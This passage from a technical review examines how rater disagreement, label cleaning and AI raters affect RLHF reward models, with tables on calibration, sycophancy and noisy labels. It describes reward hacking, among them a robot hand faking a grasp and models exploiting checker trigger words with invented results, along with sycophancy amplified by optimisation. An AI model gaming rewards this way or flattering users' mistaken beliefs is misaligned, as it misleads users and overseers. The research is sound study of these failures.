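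The researchers tested both versions on HH-RLHF, where raters judged some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Merging the two sets hides which instruction applied. They measured the share of the variation in scores that the answers themselves explained. A share of 1 would mean that hidden context had no effect. For the first version, the share was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data. It was only 0.53 on the merged data, so the method had detected the conflict without any label for it.

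They then used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one, and how accurately it predicted raters' choices on ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

| Training data and method | Harmful answer preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
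| Harmlessness only, single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Merged, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Merged, mean and standard deviation | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same model, cautious scoring | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Merged, several fixed scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same model, cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Cautious scoring replaces an answer's mean score with a value that the score should exceed in 99% of contexts. In the first version, this value is μ − 2.33σ. Answers that are helpful but harmful lose the most because their scores vary widely.

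Recording the disagreement did not protect the reward models by itself. When judged by average scores, both distributional models preferred the harmful answer more often than the ordinary model did. The improvement came when the researchers deliberately used the spread of scores to penalise divisive answers, so it was not an accident of the data. The conflict in this test was also between two sets of instructions, which may make it easier to detect than disagreement among people following the same instructions. The researchers tested only the reward models' choices and did not train a policy using those models.

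Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with real disagreement between raters and measured how well each reward model could distinguish contested comparisons from agreed ones. Their detection score is the probability that a model's confidence is lower on a randomly chosen contested comparison than on a randomly chosen agreed one, so a score of 0.5 is chance.

| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | Detection, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Detection, HelpSteer2 |
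|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, merged labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Single score, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, 2023 method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, new method | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution over five scores | Not tested | Not tested | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Models with a single score did slightly worse than chance, even when trained on every rater's label. Size didn't help. A public reward model with 27 billion parameters scored 0.494 on MultiPref, and one with 70 billion scored 0.400, so the larger model tended to score the contested comparisons more decisively.

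The new mean-and-variance method uses ties and the strength of raters' preferences, which the 2023 method ignores. It treats a small difference between two scores as a tie, a larger one as a slight preference and a still larger one as a significant preference, then trains the model to match the proportion of raters who gave each verdict. The 2023 method was much less accurate.

Detection was still weak. At 0.648, the best model would rank a contested comparison and an agreed one in the wrong order about a third of the time. The text of a prompt and its answers may not contain enough information to predict disagreement, or the training sets may have been too small for the models to learn to predict it. A reward model that can barely detect contested comparisons is unlikely to be less confident specifically where raters disagree.

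### AI judges on contested comparisons

Zhang and colleagues also gave an AI judge the same groups of comparisons and let it declare a tie. The table shows how often it named a winner.

| Comparisons | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| No rater opposed the winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most raters called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Contested | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Contested, with strong preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

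The judge declared ties more often when people saw little difference between the answers, but when people disagreed strongly, it picked a side as often as when they agreed.

The researchers used their five-score model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' requests. On 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and WildBench's AI judge always favoured compliance. Another six prompts were unclear, and one model asked the user for clarification. The model that asked lost in five of those six cases.

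In a separate test on unclear prompts, answers that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, while answers that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. A policy trained on such scores would learn to answer the laptop question straight away, or to cover several kinds of owner, before it learned to ask about the budget.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies measures how confident a policy becomes after training on contested data. A direct test would need equal numbers of unanimous and contested comparisons, matched for obvious features such as the difference in answer length. A brief search found no such experiment, though one may exist.

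MultiPref is probably large enough to test this. In Zhang and colleagues' test sample, 25% of comparisons had a winner that no rater opposed and 36% were contested. At those rates, the full dataset of 10,461 comparisons would have about 2,600 of the first kind and 3,700 of the second. Researchers could train one policy on unanimous comparisons, another on the majority's choice in contested ones, and a third on all the raters' labels for the same contested comparisons. Each label in the third policy's training data would need a smaller weight, so that the extra rows did not count as extra data.

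The two policies trained on contested comparisons would differ only in their labels, with one using every rater's label and the other using the majority vote. If disagreement restrains a policy, the one trained on every label should spread its probability more widely. Comparing the majority-vote policy with the one trained on unanimous comparisons would show whether contested prompts have an effect of their own, even when the dissent is hidden. Researchers would have to sample many answers from each policy, because answers at temperature 0 would hide differences in spread, and measure each policy's distance from the reference policy at several values of β.

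## Does disagreement protect against errors that raters share?

Disagreement does little to stop a policy from learning a mistake that most raters make. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a correct one. The 30% who dissent keep the optimal policy's odds finite, but if β = 0.1 and the reference policy gives both answers equal probability, the optimal policy is still about 4,800 times as likely to give the wrong answer as the correct one.

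### Noise and bias

Collecting more labels averages out random errors (noise) but not errors that lean the same way (bias). The table compares two groups of raters. In the first, everyone prefers the correct answer but accidentally records the wrong one 30% of the time. In the second, 70% of raters sincerely prefer the wrong answer.

| Raters per comparison | Majority wrong, accidental errors | Majority wrong, shared error |
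|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% |
| 3 | 22% | 78% |
| 11 | 8% | 92% |
| 101 | Under 0.01% | Over 99.99% |

Two raters disagree 42% of the time in both groups, so an agreement rate can't show which group a developer has hired.

Adding noise to a shared error weakens it without reversing it. If a fifth of the labels in the second group flip at random, the recorded vote for the wrong answer falls from 70% to 62%, and the policy's odds in favour of that answer fall to about 130 to 1. The same flips would weaken a 70% vote for a correct answer just as much. Without the flips, even if the reference policy favours the correct answer by 99 to 1, the trained policy still favours the wrong one by 48 to 1.

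Raters can also share temporary errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that long exposure to distressing material may change what raters reward. If these changes varied independently around a stable preference, they would act as noise, which averaging reduces. But if working conditions push most raters the same way, averaging won't remove the effect, and checks that look for disagreement will miss it. The paper offers this as a hypothesis and does not measure the effect.

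Shared errors also make hiring more raters less useful. If any two raters' errors have a correlation of ρ, n raters are equivalent to only n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.1, 100 raters are equivalent to about nine.

### Length, lists and agreement with the user

AlpacaFarm's human raters chose the longer answer 62% of the time and the answer with a list 69% of the time. If these preferences were purely matters of taste and applied equally to every comparison, a policy with β = 0.1 would favour longer answers by about 130 to 1 and answers with lists by about 3,000 to 1. They are probably not purely matters of taste, since a longer answer may contain more useful information. Still, choosing the best of 16 answers roughly doubled the average answer length, from 278 to 570 characters.

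Dubois and colleagues also estimated each simulated rater's bias by comparing the majority of four of its votes with the majority of four human votes. People have no bias on this measure by definition, so it can show how well a simulated rater imitates people but not whether people share a mistake.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train reward models. When only one answer was structured, for instance as a list, the labels favoured it 65.5% of the time. The researchers then made pairs of answers that differed mainly in structure, and preference models favoured the structured version in 89.5% of them. A model that had learned the votes perfectly could show the same increase, so it need not mean that the models amplified the raters' preference. If 65.5% of raters preferred the list in every pair, such a model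 would give the list the higher score every time.

Jargon is a clearer case of disagreement failing to protect against an error. The training labels favoured it only 54.4% of the time, yet the reward models' preferences conflicted with the majority of three human judges on more than half of the pairs that tested it. The models favoured jargon more than people did, so the nearly even split in the labels had not prevented this bias. Adding comparisons in which the answer with the exaggerated feature loses lowered the rate of conflict with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5% across all five features tested.

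Raters may also favour answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that a small amount of optimisation makes such agreement more common if agreeing answers receive a higher average reward than correcting ones. When the reward model fits every vote share exactly, whether they do depends on the average log-odds of raters' votes across pairs of agreeing and correcting answers.

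Disagreement can protect against shared errors. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the answer that agrees with the user in nine pairs, but only 2% do in the tenth. The nine narrow wins add 3.6 to the total log-odds for agreement and the one heavy loss subtracts 3.9, so correction earns the higher average reward. Reducing each vote to a majority label would remove this protection, because agreement would win nine pairs and lose one. The protection also depends on a reward model flexible enough to score answers differently from pair to pair. A model that gave all agreeing answers one score and all correcting answers another would learn from the average vote of 54% and favour agreement.

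Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers earned a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, best-of-n sampling made agreement more common as n grew, and on the others it made agreement rarer. More optimisation therefore strengthened whichever tendency the reward model already had.

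### How raters judge confident wording

A split vote could discourage a model from writing "certainly" before doubtful claims if raters preferred confident wording for correct answers and hedged wording for wrong ones. For example, confident wording might win 80% of votes when the answer is right and 45% when it is wrong. A policy that could tell the two cases apart would then learn to hedge when the answer is wrong. But this requires raters to notice the errors, and confident wording makes errors harder to notice.

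Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive answers. They also thought cautious answers had more factual errors than ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, although this could be partly because better answers sound more assertive.

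Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for a similar bias in four preference datasets and found that raters disliked hedging but did not prefer emphatic certainty. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of preferred ones. Phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts. In direct comparisons, hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones.

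That is a mild tilt, but a reward model trained on these datasets had a strong one. Its average score was 4.03 for plain openings, 0.82 for emphatic ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between plain and hedged openings corresponds to a 99.7% vote for the plain one. The test used unfinished answers such as "I think it's", so the gap might be smaller for complete answers.

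A policy can sound overconfident without using words like "certainly". In the same study, people relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. Training that only removes hedges may therefore mislead users as much as training that adds expressions of certainty.

### Reward models and stated confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models favour high stated confidence regardless of an answer's quality. They added a line with a random confidence score, 7 to 10 for high confidence or 0 to 3 for low, to answers from RewardBench. Some tests compared copies of the same answer that differed only in this score. Another gave the worse answer high confidence and the better one low confidence.

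| Result | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 DPO | Llama 3 reward model | The same Llama model after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the better answer, no confidence shown | 92% | 75% | 83% | 82% |
| Prefers high confidence on a good answer | 97% | 60% | 97% | 64% |
| Prefers high confidence on a bad answer | 87% | 59% | 94% | 38% |
| Prefers a confident bad answer to an unconfident good one | 59% | 36% | 52% | 31% |

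Two of the three uncorrected models preferred high confidence almost automatically, even on answers they would otherwise have rejected. Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets generally contain no explicit confidence scores. Raters had probably never judged such scores, so the reward models had no disagreement about them to learn from. The preference must have carried over from other features of the data.

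Leng and colleagues propose two remedies. PPO-M retrains the reward model on copies of the same answer with different confidence scores. With y_w as the preferred answer and y_l as the rejected one, the loss is

L = − average of [ln σ(r(y_w, high) − r(y_w, low)) + ln σ(r(y_l, low) − r(y_l, high))]

High confidence should then raise the score of a preferred answer and lower the score of a rejected one. This produced the corrected model in the table.

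PPO-C leaves the reward model unchanged. It removes the stated confidence from the answer, obtains a score r for the rest, and compares it with a running average m of recent scores. With confidence s on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward becomes

r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5)

An answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8 if its stated confidence is 0.9 and loses 0.8 if its confidence is 0.1. The signs reverse for answers that score below average.

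The next table averages results over six sets of questions, each answered both directly and with step-by-step reasoning. The error is the expected calibration error of the model's stated confidence.

| Training | Llama 3 8B, error | Llama 3 8B, accuracy | Mistral 7B, error | Mistral 7B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.387 | 54.9% | 0.369 | 58.5% |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.355 | 59.2% | 0.369 | 59.5% |
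| PPO with requests for confidence, uncorrected reward model | 0.403 | 58.8% | 0.373 | 59.6% |
| PPO-M | 0.315 | 60.2% | 0.299 | 59.6% |
| PPO-C | 0.271 | 59.7% | 0.324 | 59.7% |

Both methods improved calibration without reducing accuracy. Leng and colleagues say that ordinary PPO makes calibration worse, but on average it improved Llama's calibration and left Mistral's unchanged. Llama's answers became more accurate, which reduces calibration error even if stated confidence stays high. The harm is clearer for Llama in the third row, where it had to state confidence scores during training and the uncorrected reward model rated them. On some question sets, Llama's confidence after this training was unrelated to whether its answers were right.

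A version for DPO lowered Mistral's average error from 0.362 to 0.224. Ordinary DPO on the same additional comparisons lowered it to 0.283, so the new loss accounts for less than half of the improvement.

Neither PPO-M nor PPO-C corrects a mistake that most raters share. PPO-M treats the preferred answer as the one that deserves confidence, and PPO-C treats high-scoring answers the same way. If 70% of raters prefer a wrong answer, both methods will usually reward the model for stating it confidently.

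### Calibration before and after preference training

Other recent work mostly measures the probabilities that models give to the options in multiple-choice questions. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) concludes that base models are reasonably well calibrated on such questions, and that instruction tuning and preference training worsen calibration even when accuracy improves. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, preference-trained models had calibration errors of 14% to 20%. Further training on questions with known answers reduced the errors to 2% to 7%.

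According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), earlier research found that instruction-tuned models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their probabilities, but still tended to be too high. One suggested reason is that models imitate the way people express uncertainty.

Overconfidence can grow without human raters. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on maths problems, with a reward based only on whether the answer was correct. A measure of overconfidence on competition problems rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Shared human bias or the loss of human disagreement cannot explain this rise. A reward for correctness alone does not encourage a model to lower its confidence when it may be wrong.

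Training can reward calibrated confidence directly. A simple reward is 1 − (s − c)², where s is the stated confidence and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability q, the average reward is highest at s = q. If c came from one rater's vote instead, the confident wrong answer in the 70% example would get the highest average reward when the model stated 70% confidence. Dissent would lower the stated confidence from 100% to the share of raters who approve the answer, not to its chance of being correct.

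*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that training of this general kind reduced confident errors more than tenfold. Most of the model's remaining errors came with low confidence.

The method works less well if the model begins with a narrow range of confidence, because reinforcement learning can only reward statements that the model produces. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), average confidence after such training was only 9.7% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, although accuracy was 39.1% lower. First training the model on examples with a wide range of well-calibrated confidence improved the results of all five methods tested without reducing accuracy.

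### Are systematic errors the dangerous ones?

According to a long-standing argument in AI safety, a capable model can learn raters' systematic errors because they follow patterns, so the best predictor of raters' choices also predicts their mistakes. Optimising for predicted approval then favours answers that exploit those mistakes. In an early experiment with human feedback, a robot hand learned to move between the camera and a ball so that it appeared to be holding the ball. Raters who all saw the same misleading view had no reason to disagree.

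Deep networks can learn from data with many wrong labels, but only while the correct label remains more common than any single wrong one. For example, they can learn to recognise handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one. This tolerance of random errors might suggest that a modest human bias would cause only a modest loss, but it does not extend to a mistake shared by 70% of raters, which makes the wrong label the most common.

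Researchers can test the two kinds of error more cleanly in reinforcement learning with automatic checkers, because they know the right answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such training and found that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than how often they occur. In one study, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.0% on a maths test after training with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% after training without errors. Even random errors can be too frequent, however, and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed.

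Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors on arithmetic problems. Moderate random errors slowed learning but had little effect on final performance. To create a systematic error, they made the checker accept any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it and still reasoned mostly correctly, but accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a perfect checker. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code followed by an invented result, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes, because the model learned to produce the answers that triggered the error.

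Gupta and Joshi report that when a trigger word worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it, because answers containing the word earned too little compared with other answers. Disagreement among raters could protect a policy in the same way if a correct answer wins more votes than a flawed one, but not if most raters prefer the flawed answer.

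## Does cleaning the labels raise risk?

Cleaning the labels usually improves a trained model on the measures researchers report, mostly win rates. It also tends to make the reward model more confident where people disagree. A developer can offset this by raising β, but can't tell from win rates that the change is needed.

On the laptop question, a developer could clean the labels in five ways:

- correct the fourth rater's label from B to A
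- drop the comparison because the raters split
- replace the four labels with the majority's choice
- discard everything the fourth rater labelled, here and elsewhere
- have an AI model label the comparison instead of people

The table gives the likely effects. "Reward error" means how far the reward model's scores are from the true quality of the answers.

| Operation | Reward error | Confidence on contested comparisons | Minority judgements |
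|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting mistaken labels | Falls when the errors are predictable (measured) | Rises (inferred) | Lost where dissent looks like error (inferred) |
| Dropping contested comparisons | Often falls, but may rise if little data remains (inferred from the policies' quality) | Rises (inferred) | Lost on the dropped prompts (inferred) |
| Taking the majority vote | Falls slightly (measured) | Rises (measured) | Lost from the labels (measured) |
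| Removing inconsistent raters | Unknown | Rises (inferred) | Harm labels become stricter (measured) |
| Using AI raters | Random error falls, shared error remains (inferred) | Rises (inferred) | Much of the variation disappears (measured) |

Zhang and colleagues measured a rise in confidence in their reward models for MultiPref, which were more decisive on contested comparisons after training on merged labels.

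### How much confidence cleaning adds

Take 400 prompts like the laptop question, each with four raters from a population in which 75% prefer the decisive answer. Assume again that the reward model gives all decisive answers one score and all open-ended answers another. All four raters choose the decisive answer with probability p⁴ and the open-ended one with probability (1 − p)⁴. If the developer keeps only unanimous comparisons, the odds in the remaining labels are

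(p/(1 − p))⁴

and the score gap, which is the logarithm of these odds, becomes four times as large. With n raters it becomes n times as large.

| Labels kept | Prompts left | Recorded share for the decisive answer | Score gap | β that gives the original policy odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four votes | 100% | 75% | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| Majority's choice, ties dropped | 79% | 94% | 2.68 | 0.24 |
| Unanimous comparisons only | 32% | 99% | 4.39 | 0.40 |

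Keeping only unanimous comparisons has the same effect on the policy as dividing β by four. At β = 0.1 and even reference odds, the policy's odds in favour of the decisive answer rise from 59,000 to 1 to about 10¹⁹ to 1. Raising β to 0.4 restores the original odds at every vote share. Majority voting widens the log-odds gap between the answers by a factor of 2.4 to 2.6 at vote shares between 60% and 95%, so a larger β can undo nearly all of that effect.

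This remedy works less well if the reward model can't tell contested prompts from clear ones. The filter removes 68% of the laptop-like prompts but none of the prompts the whole population agrees on. The model then learns to score answers about laptops mostly from questions with undisputed answers, where being decisive is usually right.

The same filter helps if the dissent is accidental. If everyone prefers the decisive answer and a quarter of the labels are mistakes, keeping only unanimous comparisons cuts the share of wrong labels from 25% to about 1%, so the larger score gap is closer to the truth.

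### Evidence that cleaning helps

Yeh and Li (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Clean First, Align Later*, testing 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO and scored its answers with a separate reward model. The table gives the average score for some of the methods.

| Treatment of the data | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
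|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove labels that most of six reward models reject | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse those labels instead | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove labels that GPT-4o rejects | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Reverse those labels instead | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |

Removing labels selected by a vote of six reward models improved the score on all four datasets, while reversing the same labels improved it on only one. Yeh and Li also tested removal with seven other training methods, including IPO and robust DPO. Across all eight methods and four datasets, it raised the average score in 30 of 32 cases. The judge was not one of the six voting models, but it may rate responses similarly, which would favour this method.

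To see why reversal did worse, the researchers read 50 HelpSteer2 comparisons that the vote had flagged and 50 that it had kept. Many of the flagged comparisons had poor prompts, such as a greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Some of their labels were correct, so reversing them added errors.

Removing vague prompts could also remove the safeguard, because raters who interpret an unclear prompt differently have good reason to disagree. A model trained on the remaining data learns mainly from clear requests, and the average scores don't show how it handles vague ones. Yeh and Li also note that, without known correct labels, they can't count how many good labels each method removed.

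*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, from July 2026, uses several raters' labels for each comparison. It estimates how often each rater records a win, a loss or a tie for each of the three possible true preferences. It then uses these estimates to infer the true preferences, and repeats both steps until the results settle. The method drops comparisons that it judges to be ties, which made up 29% of MultiPref and 32% of HelpSteer2, compared with about 12% when every rater counted equally.

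Win rates rose in 32 of 36 tests across two language models, two datasets, three training methods and three measures. For Llama 3 trained with DPO on MultiPref, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. Many of the other gains were smaller, and the paper marks only some as statistically significant.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate flip rate ε for each comparison from the answers' lengths, probabilities and implied rewards. If q is the model's predicted vote for the recorded winner, the loss is

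L = − average of ln((1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q))

With ε = 0.2, the prediction that best fits the three-to-one laptop vote is 92%, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.4 instead of 1.1. With ε at 0.25 or above, the best-fitting gap grows without limit. The correction removes an error if the dissenter misclicked, but a real preference if a quarter of the population wants B.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on a one-billion-parameter model, with and without deliberately reversed labels. The table gives the win rate against the model before preference training. HH Golden is a variant of HH-RLHF.

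| Training labels | UltraFeedback, DPO | UltraFeedback, corrected | HH Golden, DPO | HH Golden, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.0% | 66.9% | 87.0% | 88.7% |
| 40% reversed | 64.4% | 69.8% | 26.9% | 78.6% |

The method helped greatly with planted errors but hardly at all with the original labels. The planted errors were also unusually predictable. The researchers computed a flip probability from each comparison's features and reversed every label whose probability exceeded 0.8, so the features fully determined which labels were wrong.

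*RE-PO* weights each label by its estimated probability of being correct, and raised AlpacaEval 2 win rates by up to 7.0%. These weights can reinforce the model's existing preference. As the model becomes more confident in A, a label for B looks less likely to be correct and gets less weight, which makes the model even more confident in A. For the laptop vote, if raters are right 80% of the time, Bayes' rule leads to the same score gap of 2.4. *RE-PO* proves that its estimates recover raters' true reliability if the model is perfectly calibrated, but preference training often makes calibration worse.

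Pan and colleagues instead look for labels that conflict with the model's predictions for similar texts. They use optimal transport to match labels to predictions so that the total difference across all matches is as small as possible. The difference for each match is the distance between the two texts' numerical representations plus the mismatch between label and prediction. They leave a chosen share of the labels unmatched and do not train on them.

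With planted errors in the training labels, this method cut the reward model's squared error by about a quarter on HelpSteer (0.083 to 0.063) and by more than a third on PKU-SafeRLHF (0.089 to 0.057). Pan and colleagues then used the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models to train a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO. Its safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, was 0.745 with the new method's reward model and 0.727 with the ordinarily trained one.

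Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when errors follow patterns that resemble genuine preferences. A bias shared by most raters can produce such a pattern. If most raters favour lists, their labels match neighbouring labels and stay in the data, while labels from raters who disagree look like outliers. Cleaning can then remove the only evidence that the majority is wrong.

These studies mainly report win rates, rewards, accuracy and safety scores, which don't show whether the policy's answers became less varied or whether quality falls as optimisation continues. Pan and colleagues come closest to measuring calibration, because squared error depends partly on it. But their test gives each answer one correct label, so a model gets no credit for predicting a split vote. Xu and colleagues removed UltraFeedback comparisons with small score differences from their test set,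 which excludes many cases where high confidence would be a fault.

The experiments that added random flips do suggest that removing such errors should reduce over-optimisation. They say less about removing genuine dissent.

### What developers report removing

Anthropic and NVIDIA have both cleaned labels before training. Anthropic removed the weakest preferences, and NVIDIA excluded about half the HelpSteer2 ratings. These accounts date from 2022 and 2024, and current practice may differ.

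Dropping weak preferences is less drastic than dropping contested comparisons. If every rater thinks two answers are about equally good, the policy loses little by not learning to choose between them. But near-ties can still restrain a reward model, as the ties did in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

Researchers also filter by margin. Before adding errors to UltraFeedback for an experiment, Xu and colleagues removed comparisons in which the two responses' scores differed by 0.5 or less, leaving 42,400 of 61,100. They wanted cleaner labels for the experiment, so this does not show what developers do with their own data.

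### Removing inconsistent raters

The best evidence that filtering raters changes the labels comes from *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. It uses *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which 100 people in the United States rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater, they divided the variance of the scores within a theme by the variance within random groups of that rater's scores. They counted a rater as consistent if this ratio was low.

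The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, so filtering out inconsistent raters makes the labels stricter. The paper's main result is that this filtering reverses the majority's harm judgement on 18.6% of prompts.

The 18.6% figure probably overstates the effect. In the simulation behind it, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took their majority vote. Compared with draws from all raters, the majority changed on 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts when the five came from the consistent half, and on 11 when they came from the inconsistent half. The 18.6% seems to add the two counts together. Filtering out the inconsistent raters would then have changed about 11% of the labels.

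The measure of consistency may also favour strict raters. A rater who gives every prompt about self-harm a score of 100 has no variance within that theme, while one who gives a low score to a question about avoiding risks and a high score to a request for methods has a lot, even though that distinction is sensible. Part of the link between consistency and strictness could therefore come from the measure itself.

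Stricter labels could make a model refuse more dangerous requests, more harmless ones, or both. The paper includes no model trained on the filtered labels and leaves open whether filtering or weighting would improve a reward model.

Some inconsistent ratings contain almost no information. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Researchers examined 44 cases in which someone had given identical content scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that in 25 cases the content gave no basis for a preference, and that another 14 involved competing considerations, such as whether a neutral answer about a celebrity was balanced or evasive. Removing the first kind of rating loses little information, but the second kind reflects real uncertainty about what a good answer is.

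Estimates of reliability can be poor for other reasons. On MultiPref, *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment* found that most of the raters with the lowest scores had labelled very few comparisons. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so the paper used each rating's position in the record instead. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets do not reliably include rater identities, which limits how many developers could filter this way.

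Filtering may also change how people rate. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on data labelling and found that workers in insecure jobs often give the answers they think the client wants, to avoid losing pay. If workers expect to lose work for disagreeing, some will hide their disagreement, and the agreement rate will rise even if their judgements have not changed.

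### When the losing answer is also acceptable

A majority vote can discard an answer that most raters would have accepted. In *Hidden Consensus*, 20 Malaysian participants judged whether each of three answers to a prompt was acceptable, without having to choose a winner. Three participants rated the answers to each of the 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, two or more answers were each accepted by at least two raters. In one example, Malaysia's year of independence could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

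Participants accepted 65% of all answers. If each judgement were an independent random draw with that acceptance rate, about 80% of prompts would have two or more answers with majority support, so lenient raters are enough to explain the observed 79%. The figure is therefore weak evidence that the answers represent distinct cultural viewpoints, although some of the participants' written reasons support that reading.

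*Hidden Consensus* shows that answers raters didn't choose are often still acceptable. A forced choice doesn't record whether the losing answer was acceptable, so DPO lowers its probability relative to the winner's either way. The effect on a policy is an inference, because the study did not include training a model.

In a related measurement, *PluriHarms* found that models that adapted to individual raters predicted harm judgements significantly better than models built around consensus. Ali and colleagues' full-consensus result is weaker evidence because so little data remained.

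### AI raters as a form of cleaning

Replacing human raters with one AI model can remove random mistakes, but it also removes the disagreements that would have exposed some of the remaining errors. Suppose a developer has two labels for each of 1,000 comparisons, and an expert settles every disagreement correctly. If the labels come from two people who each make independent mistakes 20% of the time, they will disagree on 320 comparisons and both be wrong on 40, and those 40 wrong labels will remain after the expert's review.

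Suppose an AI rater is wrong on 10% of comparisons but gives the same label both times. The two labels never conflict, so the expert reviews none of the comparisons and 100 wrong labels remain. The AI rater makes half as many mistakes as a person, yet the final dataset has more than twice as many errors. Those errors are also more likely to follow patterns that a policy can learn to exploit.

Tests of AI raters usually measure how well they agree with people. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test of whether an AI rater represents a group of people at least as well as one of its members does. The test needs at least three people and 50 to 100 examples. On nine of the ten datasets studied, at least one AI model passed with some choice of prompt.

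An AI rater can pass a test of how well it agrees with people by sharing their mistakes. When 70% of people prefer a wrong answer, two randomly chosen people agree 58% of the time. An AI rater that always chooses the wrong answer agrees with a random person 70% of the time, so it seems to represent the group better than a person does. Calderon and colleagues warn that comparisons with majority votes overlook individual judgements, and offer a variant of the test that accounts for minority opinions.

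Having people check the AI's labels helps less than it might seem. Munir and colleagues report that workers are much more likely to confirm a plausible machine suggestion than to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. Their labels would be more informative if they gave them before seeing the AI's choice.

Labels that developers think are human may also come from AI. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real users' prompts and to rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review. Later that month, *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) quoted another 404 Media report that OpenAI's contractors had lost their jobs for using AI to do this work.

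The quoted passage mentions "multiple" contractors but doesn't give their share of the labels, so the effect on OpenAI's data is unknown. Filtering out inconsistent raters could make the problem worse. Someone who pastes every comparison into the same chatbot may look more reliable than a colleague who reads the answers, so the filter could remove the colleague instead.

### Deliberate substitutes

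A developer who wants restraint without random errors can choose its source and strength. The simplest step is to store the number of votes for each answer. If k of n raters prefer A, the loss for a score gap s is

−k · ln σ(s) − (n − k) · ln σ(−s)

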